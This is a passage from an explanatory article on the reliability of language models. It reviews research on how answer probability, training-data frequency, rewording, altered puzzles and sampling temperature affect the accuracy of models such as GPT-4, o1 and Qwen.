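- The question should have only one defensible reading. If a careful person could argue for the model's answer, the question needs rewriting or removing.
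- The full correct answer has to fit comfortably within the output limit. It also helps to look at where the model went wrong, because an illegal move at step 40 is a real error, while an answer that breaks off after 3,000 correct moves may not be.
- People should take the same test under the same conditions, including the ban on tools. If they often fail too, the task may still be worth testing, but it isn't an easy one.

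## Does more training data on a task make a model reliable at it?

Some of the mistakes that remain after a careful check of the test are on tasks that are common on the public web, such as school arithmetic. More training examples improve accuracy, in some experiments by a great deal. But accuracy also depends on which versions of a task the examples cover, and even on whether the right answer is a likely piece of text.

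### Likely answers and unlikely ones

A model first learns to predict the next word, which is called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that such a model should therefore do better on tasks that come up often in text and on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text, and somewhat better when the question itself is likely text. They expect these effects even when probability has nothing to do with the answer, such as when reversing the order of a list of words.

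Their main example is a simple cipher called rot-13. The writer replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, going back to *a* after *z*, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Every coded sentence has exactly one correct decoding. But a model works by assigning probabilities to possible outputs, and by Bayes' rule these obey

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

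The probability of a decoded sentence, given the coded one, is proportional to how well the two fit together multiplied by how probable the decoded sentence is on its own. If a model's estimate of the fit were perfect, every wrong sentence would have a fit of zero, and the second factor would make no difference. In practice, training leaves some uncertainty about the fit, so several wrong sentences remain possible, and the second factor favors the more common ones.

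In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 gave "Sorry, Annabeth writes" when the correct decoding began "Sorry, Annathon writes". Suppose the model rates the fit of the correct name at 0.9 and that of "Annabeth" at only 0.01. If "Annabeth" is a thousand times as common in text, multiplying fit by frequency gives it a score about eleven times as high, so the model would choose the wrong name. GPT-4 also turned "Copyright Users" into "Prophetic Users", which hardly seems more likely, so probability doesn't obviously explain every error. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this multiplication, not that it actually does.

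To test the idea, the team took 100 sentences from an online news service. They made each one less likely by swapping in odd words of the same length, then shuffled the words to make it less likely still. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Shifting each letter back 13 places decodes any of these sentences equally well, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the originals correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. With 100 sentences in each set, the margin of error is about ten points at most, so the gap is too large to be chance.

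These results are for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at temperature zero and without step-by-step reasoning. The 51% is the share of sentences that the model decoded correctly, so it measures reliability across versions of a task. It gives little information about how often the model would get the same sentence right on repeated runs.

The probability of the question mattered less. When GPT-4 put sentences into the code, it got 21% of the likely ones right and 11% of the unlikely ones. The older GPT-3.5 showed no clear effect.

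The team also compared common tasks with rare ones that take the same kind of steps.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 correct | Rare version | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Making an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
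| Calculating with a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Writing in a play language | Pig Latin, with "-ay" endings | 39% | An invented version, with "-uv" endings | 13% |

The researchers searched C4, a public collection of web text, to check which versions are common. Alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, with 82% and 80% correct, which makes it less likely that backward sorting is simply harder for the model.

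A model can score poorly even on a common version of a task. The formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, is probably one of the most widespread of its kind, but GPT-4 got it right only a third of the time. The formula's being common helped GPT-4 but did not make it reliable at the task.

### When the model reasons first

A year later, the same team repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that it did far better on the rare tasks. It scored 99.9% on forming acronyms from second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. Its scores on the common and rare versions were close for all five pairs of tasks.

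Those scores were too high to show much difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. In one, every word to be sorted began with *i*, so the first letter no longer settled the order. In the other, o1 had to decode less likely sentences with a shift of 13 or 12. Scores were again higher on the common version of both tasks. Even where accuracy was the same, the length of the reasoning sometimes differed. For example, o1 wrote far more for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones.

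The probability of the answer still mattered much more than the rarity of the task. On the cipher, o1's accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. Training for reasoning had removed most of the penalty for rare tasks, but unlikely answers still lowered its accuracy. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because the model still generates each token of its reasoning by probability, or because, if it compares several lines of reasoning, it may select the one that ends in a more plausible sentence. They couldn't check either idea because OpenAI keeps o1's reasoning hidden. One possible remedy they propose is to have the model run a program, since a program that shifts letters works the same way on any sentence.

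There is less evidence from later models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method for producing written task instructions on several tasks, including shift ciphers. The instructions helped most on uncommon shifts, perhaps because they explained what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. They also improved the reasoning of o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, at low reasoning effort. The gains were uneven, and GPT-4o did worse with the new instructions at a shift of ten.

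Humanity's First Exam includes questions that go against a model's usual way of answering, which test the argument about probability less directly on models from 2026. Failures on these questions fit the argument, but the exam didn't measure how likely each correct answer was as text, so it can't confirm the cause.

### Counting examples in the training text

A more direct approach is to count how often the terms in a task appear in a model's training text. This requires the text to be public, which rules out nearly all the leading models. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and its training text, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text called the Pile. They asked GPT-J to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often the first number appeared in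 the Pile. They then subtracted the model's accuracy on the rarest tenth of numbers from its accuracy on the most common tenth.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It was more than 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. On addition, it got 88% right, with a gap of 17 points between common and rare numbers. Even the rarer numbers occur on the order of millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

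But the team had counted how often individual numbers appeared, not how often they were multiplied. The number 24 appears in dates, prices and times of day, and few of those passages involve multiplication. When the researchers counted how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer, the gap rose to 90 points. That is closer to counting worked examples, though still not the same. Common numbers may also be easier to multiply, since many are round numbers like 10 and 20, which take less work than 17. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim.

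One task showed almost no gap between rare and common numbers. After 16 worked examples, GPT-J converted decades to years perfectly for both. The rule is to add a zero, and the model apparently learned to apply it to any number.

For facts, there is also causal evidence. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as a person and their place of birth. The more such documents a model's training data contained, the more often it answered correctly, and this held for models of up to 176 billion weights. How often a fact appears predicts success on that exact fact, because one person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's.

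A skill is different, because learning it should carry over to new items. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested whether frequency helps with that too. They invented two small tasks that ordinary text wouldn't contain. In one, the model had to compare two of 100 arbitrary tokens that had a hidden order. The other was addition in which the total restarts from zero at a limit, as hours do on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible questions. The team mixed examples from half of these questions into ordinary training text, at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches, and kept the other half for testing.

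More frequent examples of a task raised accuracy on questions the models had never seen, so frequency improved the skill and not just recall. The models had between 4 million and 4 billion weights, and only the larger ones learned the rarer tasks. Models also learned less from the same number of examples when the examples came in widely separated bursts.

Huang and colleagues explain this as competition between tasks for limited room in the model. In their simplified mathematical version, a task consists of features that the model can learn, and each feature's score is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's value for that task. A model with room for *N* features learns the *N* with the highest scores. Suppose one task is ten times as common as another, and in both tasks the second feature is worth a quarter as much as the first and the third a ninth. The common task's features score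 10, 2.5 and 1.1, and the rare task's best feature scores 1, so a model needs room for four features before it learns anything about the rare task. In a small model, the updates for common tasks also undo what the model learned from the last rare example.

The largest of these models has about a fortieth as many weights as GPT-3, and the team didn't test whether the same happens in much bigger ones. If it does, training a model on a common task may not make it reliable at the rare parts of that task. For example, training on a great deal of multiplication may do little to teach it the features that matter only for unusual cases.

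### A million solved puzzles

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) avoided the problem of unknown training data by making all of it himself. He used the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square, in which the player slides the tiles until they are in order. A "teacher" program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a line of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for the tile moved at each step, and a full stop at the end. He then trained a small model of the same general type as ChatGPT's on only those lines.

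On 3,000 new boards, the model failed only twice. On 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the teacher would have made. Memorization can't explain this, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the model had seen a million of them.

Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to stop. It had assigned its first wrong moves probabilities of more than 97%. Because his program always picks the most probable token, repeating the test would produce the same failures. The results on scrambled boards also gave no sign of the problem, since the model failed there less than one time in a thousand.

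The problem was that he had scrambled the boards at random, which hardly ever leaves the tiles near their proper places. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards most likely contains none. The model played almost perfectly on well-scrambled boards and much worse on easy ones, which is the reverse of how people learn the puzzle.

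The training data did contain the last move a million times, though, because every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. Those boards appeared only as the result of earlier moves in the same line, never written out as a starting position. A person would see the same board either way, but the model had learned to continue lines that started further from the end.

Adding a few easy starting boards to the training data would probably fix this failure, but someone would first have to notice that they are missing. Such a gap is easy to spot in data for the 15 puzzle and very hard to spot in a web-sized collection of text. A large model also learns from many kinds of text, which may fill such gaps by accident, so we can't infer from this demonstration how common the gaps are in ChatGPT or Claude.

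### Why abundance may not be enough

The best-tested explanation for failures on well-covered material is that a model trained on a fact stated in one direction may fail to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then gave the models the description, the correct name was no more likely to follow than a random word.

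This makes sense because each training update raises the probability of the description after the name, but nothing raises the probability of the name after the description. More sentences in the same order wouldn't change that. Because the celebrities were fictional, the model couldn't have learned the reverse order from other text.

For famous people, the web usually contains facts in both orders. But most subjects are rarely mentioned, so many facts may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They reduced it by training models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares two existing models on one such task. Llama, which learns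 by predicting the next token, got 0%, while GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, got about 80%. A change in Llama's fine-tuning then raised its score by about 70 points. These results are for older models, but they are strong evidence that the training method, rather than a shortage of text, causes the failure.

Models receive words in chunks called tokens instead of letters, but this may not fully explain why they miscount the r's in "barrier". When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, it got 99.9% right. It could therefore identify the letters, although using them in a longer task may still be difficult. In one of the paper's counting examples, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, then answered 30 again when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29, so some mistakes that look like trouble with letters may come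 from a bias toward likely answers.

The evidence that tokens cause errors is stronger for numbers. According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), Singh and Strouse (2024) found that a leading model's accuracy at arithmetic depended on how the software split the digits, and that its errors followed regular patterns that changed with the split. This could happen because some splits misalign place values. If software cuts numbers into threes from the left, 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 6789 becomes 678 and 9. The first chunk then counts hundreds in one number and tens in the other. Cutting from the right gives 12 and 345, and 6 and 789, which line up for addition.

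Much text also gives results without the working. A weather page may print 20°C beside 68°F without the formula, and McCoy and colleagues note that writing for international readers often contains such pairs. The missing working may help explain one of their cipher results. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. People mostly use rot-13 on forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, while the other two shifts appear mainly in texts that explain ciphers, so perhaps a model learns more from a few explanations than from many coded messages. McCoy and colleagues suggest only that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from C4, and they didn't test either possibility.

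The instructions in *Strategy-Induct* helped most where examples were scarce, which also fits the idea that models lack the procedure. But in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests, including the method in the prompt barely helped, which is evidence that a missing procedure isn't the full explanation.

For images, the proposed reason is that pictures contain details that people rarely describe. Someone might caption a photo "mugs on a table" without mentioning which ones are steaming or where each one stands. This would fit the large share of visual errors in Google's exam, but the exam only identified where the errors were and didn't test why they occurred.

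Karpathy offers a last explanation, that models improve most near subjects where a program can grade the answers. The jump from GPT-4 to o1 on acronyms and rare ciphers fits this explanation. But the two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of o1's training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers. A cleaner experiment would reward one model on some gradable tasks, leave out others that are equally common in its training text, and compare the two groups. Easy grading isn't enough to make a model reliable. A program can check a decoded sentence as easily as a mathematics answer, yet o1 still got more than half of the least likely sentences wrong.

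## What happens when a familiar question is reworded or changed?

A person who can work out how many buses a school trip needs can still do it if the question calls them coaches or gives the number of pupils first. If a model has learned the skill and not just a particular wording, its answers should also stay correct after such changes. Researchers test this with paraphrases, which change only the wording of a question, and with variants, which change its names, numbers or conditions and may change the answer.

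### New wording, same meaning

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded questions from four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrote each question several times, for instance by reordering its clauses or making it more formal. The team discarded rewordings that were nearly identical to the original and used automatic checks to remove those that seemed to change its meaning. They also turned off random token selection so that chance would not affect the comparison.

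For each question, Faghih and colleagues compared the model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the rewordings. GPT-4.1's accuracy on 970 GSM8K questions barely changed, from 94.0% on the originals to 93.6% on the rewordings. But the paper's percentages imply that the model got about 17 questions wrong that it had first got right, and about 13 right that it had first got wrong. The result therefore changed on 30 questions, or 3.1%, which they call the mismatch rate. The flip rate, which counts only the questions the model first got right, was 1.9%.

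The mismatch rates above 23% come from two of the smallest models. One of them, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on 385 TruthfulQA questions both before and after rewording, although its result changed on 89 of them. Only about half of these changes were between right and wrong, with 22 right answers lost and 22 gained. On the other 45 questions, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and not answering, which the study also counts as a mismatch.

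Wording mattered much more for factual questions that the models rarely answered correctly. GPT-4o had a flip rate of 2.0% on GSM8K but 31.9% on SimpleQA, where it got only about a fifth of the original questions right. The better models in this study were fairly stable on familiar school arithmetic.

If a model's score came only from memorizing the original wording, rewording would mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. But GPT-4.1 gained nearly as many correct answers on GSM8K as it lost, so memorized wording can't fully explain its score.

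The team also asked models to reword SimpleQA questions themselves before answering. Six of the seven models tested got more questions right, but some also got many more wrong because they declined to answer fewer questions. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

### Bad rewordings and rigid grading

If a rewording drops a number or adds an ambiguity, the question is faulty, and a wrong answer to it doesn't show that the model is inconsistent. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions for the study. On the GSM8K pairs, they agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time, so up to 7.6% of the rewordings may have changed the meaning.

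Faulty rewordings probably make GPT-4.1 look less reliable than it is. It got every wording right on only 70.0% of GSM8K questions, compared with 94.0% on the original wording alone. If 7.6% of rewordings were faulty and the faults fell at random, nearly half of the questions with eight rewordings would include at least one faulty version. Average accuracy across the rewordings also fell by roughly the same amount for strong and weak models, between 3.3 and 6.4 points, as we would expect if they were all given the same faulty questions.

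Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter check that also required GPT-5 to agree that the meaning was unchanged. Agreement with the human checkers rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate barely changed for Llama-3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%, but it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The team concludes that its findings hold up. The general pattern does, but a third to a half of the apparent instability in the strongest models disappeared.

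Grading can also create false failures. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that some of the sensitivity to wording comes from rigid answer matching. For example, a grading program might look for a number after the words "The answer is". If a casually reworded question leads the model to reply "That'd be 85", the program marks a correct answer wrong.

Faghih and colleagues took some precautions against this. Their software treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. On the factual questions, four models graded each reply, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed. But two of the graders were small models, and any grading error that affects one wording and not another will look like inconsistency.

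A follow-up by the same team, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate these causes. The team gave four models seven wordings of each question and ran each wording five times, with some randomness in token selection. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed more often between wordings than between reruns of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in 6.6% of reruns and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings.

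Random grading errors would raise both of those figures, so they can't explain the gap. Bad rewordings can't explain all of it either, because human checkers disagreed with the follow-up's stricter checks on only 2 to 3% of pairs. Some of the gap might still come from wordings that change the format of the reply, but the comparison is good evidence that wording affects these models beyond random variation between runs.

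It also means that rerunning one prompt overstates how consistent a model is. When the team tried five wordings once each instead of one wording five times, the chance that all five answers were right fell by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points, and the chance that at least one was right rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

### Similar scores, different reliability

The follow-up was mainly meant to compare models that look equally good. For each question, Faghih and colleagues measured the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly, which they call the question's accessibility. The spread of these shares across a benchmark is the model's accessibility profile.

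Average accuracy doesn't show how much a model's answers depend on wording. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 80% of questions correctly in every wording and the rest incorrectly in every wording. A second might answer every question correctly in 80% of its wordings. Both average 80%. If five people each ask the same question in their own words, the first model gives all five a correct answer on 80% of questions, but the second does so on only about 33% (0.8⁵). If only one of the five answers has to be correct, the second model almost never fails, while the first still fails on 20% of questions.

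In general, if a question has accessibility *A*, then

chance that all *k* wordings succeed = *A*ᵏ

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ.

The team averages each quantity over all the questions to get the two scores it compares. With two wordings, the scores always add up to twice the model's average accessibility. So if two models have the same average accessibility and one has a higher first score, its second score must be lower by the same amount.

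The team tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks, using at least five wordings of every question. On GSM8K, four models had accuracies within 2.8 points of one another, but the share of questions they got right in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. All the models answered the same wordings, so flawed wordings are unlikely to explain much of this difference.

GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026, and the much older Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average score on a test of calling software tools. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher when a model had to succeed on all five wordings of a request, but 6.8 points lower when one success was enough. It would therefore be the better choice for a company whose software acts on every reply without checking it, while Qwen-3 1.7B would solve more requests if a program could test each reply and try again.

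Such reversals are common but usually small. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two scores ranked the models in opposite orders about half the time. Both differences were larger than two points in only 11 pairs. A benchmark score is still a good rough guide to which models are reliable, but it isn't enough to choose between two models with similar scores.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help either. With reasoning mode switched on, six Qwen-3 models got more GSM8K questions right in every wording. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, their average accuracy fell by 3.0 points, and the share of questions they got right in every wording fell by 10.9 points. The 8B model became more accurate on the original MMLU questions but less reliable across rewordings.

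### New names and numbers

Changing a question's numbers usually changes its answer, so a model can't rely on a remembered answer as it could if the question were only reworded. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in new values to make many versions of each. Some versions also include irrelevant remarks, such as a note that some of the kiwis being counted are smaller than average. Both kinds of change lowered the scores of common models.

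Later researchers disagree about how much the Apple study shows. Nezhurina and colleagues, who ran a similar test, argue that it offers no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in strong models, and that GPT-4o and even Llama 3 8B handled the changed problems well. Critics have also questioned the size of the drop on statistical grounds, because scores on a small test vary by chance when the questions change. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly will usually score between 91 and 99 on a set of 100, so a drop of two or three points on one new set is weak evidence of a real decline.

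Changing the numbers in a word problem can also make the arithmetic harder, even if the story stays the same. A fair test has to keep the arithmetic equally difficult, or at least compare the model with people on both versions.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed names in logic problems instead. Models had to pick the negation of a formula from four options. The formula's parts were single letters, phrases about films or random 20-character strings, none of which affects the logic. On the longest formulas, OpenAI's o3 was right 88% of the time with letters and 62% with random strings. The team reports that letters always worked best, but in its own results Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both on those formulas, and DeepSeek-R1 did far better with random strings than with letters on shorter ones. Random strings also take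 up several tokens each, so some errors may come from miscopying them.

The same study tested irrelevant remarks on a larger scale. In its word problems, the model has to track who gives how many apples to whom. With four irrelevant people in the story, DeepSeek-R1 solved 65% of the problems at least once in five attempts. After the team added 60 irrelevant sentences, such as remarks about how generous someone is, that fell to 25%. For o1 it fell from 40% to 25%, which could be chance because there were only 20 problems of each kind. Sixty sentences also add much more text than one remark about kiwis, so length may have caused some of the errors.

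### Alice's brothers and sisters

The most striking results with changed numbers come from a one-line problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026). Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If she has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too.

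The team made four versions of the problem that differ only in the numbers, none of which is above seven. It ran each version at least 30 times per model and prompt style. The best average scores were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. Most other models averaged below 40%, and several never gave a right answer.

GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and wrong nearly every time on another, so its score of 48% doesn't mean it was guessing. The team ran each of these versions 60 times, which gives a margin of error of at most 13 points, so luck can't explain the difference. The pattern stayed much the same when the prompt asked the model to think carefully or to give only a number.

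To narrow down the cause, the team asked three control questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had almost always failed the original problem did well on all three, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The question about girls has the same answer as the original, the number of sisters plus one, which rules out trouble with the addition. The answer's probability is also unlikely to be the cause, since the models easily produced the same number for a different question.

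The models' remaining difficulty is working out who counts as the brother's sisters, and Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models don't recognise the versions as the same problem. It is still unexplained why some numbers lead to the right reasoning and others don't. The researchers acknowledge that their problems lack variety, and four sets of numbers are too few to reveal a pattern.

Asking several times and taking the most common answer wouldn't have helped, because on the versions that were hard for a model, its most common answer was wrong. The models often gave confident, plausible explanations for these wrong answers.

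Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the original problem. The new model got nearly all four versions right, as well as versions with Bob in place of Alice. Its score dropped sharply on a problem with both Alice and Bob, which the team had not yet published. The team suspects that the original problem was in the model's training data. A month is little time for that to happen, but similar riddles about siblings were probably already on the web.

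The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem to see whether such training could produce this pattern. Its score rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions, including those about Bob, but it still did badly on the problem with both children. This shows that a model can learn one template almost perfectly without learning the simple idea behind it, though not that this happened to Claude.

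Reasoning models did better but still failed often. The team tested them on a newer version of the problem, about male and female friends, with a sentence added to remove ambiguity. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, while the largest conventional models stayed below 20%. R1's results still varied widely depending on the numbers in the problem, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, which is much harder. One smaller model that learned from R1's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 but 0.3% on the friends problem, so it was consistently wrong rather than erratic.

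OpenAI's o1-preview was more accurate and much steadier. The paper's introduction reports strong fluctuations for o3-mini, but its results section reports only weak ones. As with most leading models, outsiders can't tell whether either model was trained on similar problems.

### Famous puzzles made easy

A small change can also make a hard question easy. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles from the web and edited each one by hand to make the answer obvious. They call the edited versions "unpuzzles". One begins like the classic puzzle about 100 closed lockers in a row.

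In the original, the first person opens every locker and the second closes every second one. The third changes every third locker, opening it if closed and closing it if open. The pattern continues until 100 people have walked past. The question is how many lockers are open at the end.

Each locker changes once for every divisor of its number. Locker 12 changes when persons 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 come past, which is six times, so it ends up closed. Divisors come in pairs, such as 1 × 12, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, so the number of changes is even unless the locker's number is a square. Locker 9 changes only for persons 1, 3 and 9, because 3 pairs with itself, so it ends up open. There are ten square numbers from 1 to 100, so ten lockers end up open.

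In the easy version, only the first two people walk past. The first opens every locker and the second closes every other one, which leaves 50 open. Google's Gemini answered ten to both this version and the original.

Ten is a very odd wrong answer for two people and 100 lockers, since a model that had misjudged where to start might have said 49 or 51. But ten is the correct answer to the famous puzzle, so the error points to recall of the original rather than trouble with the easy question.

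The table shows how six of the models did. The team also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the story.

| Model | Original puzzles (97) | Easy versions (97) | Easy versions (64) | Same logic, new story (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
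| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better on the new stories than on the easy versions of the famous puzzles. In one easy version, an island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can all end up maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. The new story replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch teams in the same way.

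These gaps are probably too large because of how the team chose the questions. It told the puzzle editors to check that large models still failed each easy version, and to try again if the models solved it. For the new stories, it did the opposite and kept only those that could be solved by the model that wrote them. Other models also did better on the new stories, but questions that one model can solve tend to be easier for others too. For o3, the improvement from 75% to 80% is only about three questions.

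The content of the wrong answers is better evidence. Four people read the solutions and looked for steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle. They found them in 32 of o1's approximately 39 wrong solutions, and 22 of those were almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. About four in five wrong solutions from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also contained steps or assumptions from the original.

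In one answer, o1 failed an easy version of a well-known question about Linda, a former student activist. The original asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is bank teller, since adding a condition can never make something more likely. The easy version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 recognised the original question, described its usual options and explained the rule about added conditions, then wrongly chose bank teller.

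Some of these errors may have happened because the model took the change for a typing mistake. The easy version of the chameleon puzzle differs from the original by only two characters, so someone who knows the original could reasonably make that assumption. A good reply would then mention the mismatch before answering. o1 referred to the "classic form" of the Linda question but didn't say that the new one had a different answer.

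People misread altered questions too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Failing an altered riddle is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason at all. The practical worry is that when a real question resembles a famous one, the model may answer the famous one instead. Weeraman's car-wash question may mislead models in a similar way, since people normally walk a distance of 50 metres.

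### Which results cover models from 2026?

Only the study on accessibility profiles tested a model from 2026, GPT-5.4-Mini, which is small and not one of OpenAI's strongest. The first paraphrase study and the studies of the Alice problems and the unpuzzles all tested models from 2025 or earlier, and *GSM-Symbolic* dates from 2024. The exact figures from these studies shouldn't be applied to GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

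Scores on the unpuzzles were rising quickly. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 17.5% of them right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 19.6% and o3 got 74.2%. Current models would probably do better. But the unpuzzles and the Alice problems are now public, so a high score today could also come from training on them. The Llama experiment shows how misleading such a score can be. Anyone repeating these tests would need to write new puzzles and new templates, rather than only change the numbers in the old ones.

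The closest evidence on the leading models of 2026 comes from Humanity's First Exam, where they did worse on whole families of related prompts than on single answers. But the exam combines changed versions with repeated runs, so we can't tell from the scores how many failures came from the changes and how many would have happened if the same prompt had been run again.

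## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

A chatbot can get a question right, then get it wrong when someone pastes the same words into a new conversation. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly by chance. Some variation remains even when this random selection is turned off, because of the way computers round numbers.

### What temperature does

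Before each pick, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, and the temperature controls how much a difference in score counts. If two tokens have scores *a* and *b* and the temperature is *T*, then

odds of the first against the second = e^((*a* − *b*)/*T*) to 1.

Suppose a model is adding 48 and 37, and only two answers have any real chance. The right one, 85, has a score of 5.2, and the wrong one, 75, has 3.0.

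| Temperature | Odds of 85 against 75 | Chance of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 0.7 | 23 to 1 | 95.9% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the odds grow without limit. At exactly zero the formula is undefined, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Temperature never changes which token scores highest, so a lower setting helps here only because 85 already had the higher score.

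The randomness in these picks comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the same seed gives the same picks if everything else about the calculation is identical. People running a model on their own computer can often arrange this, but users of a hosted service usually can't.

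### How one word changes the answer

In a long answer, even rare departures from the likeliest token add up. If a model has a 99.9% chance of picking the likeliest token at each step, it has only a 37% chance of picking it every time in a 1,000-token answer. Two long answers to the same prompt will therefore seldom match word for word.

Most of these differences are harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", but some change the reasoning. Take the problem about Alice, who has three brothers and six sisters. Suppose the model has written "Her brother has". If the next word is "Alice", the sentence may continue "Alice and her six sisters, so seven", which is right, but if the next word is "the", it may continue "the same sisters as Alice, so six", which is wrong. If those two words have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, about three runs in ten would start toward the wrong answer, though the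 model might still correct the mistake later.

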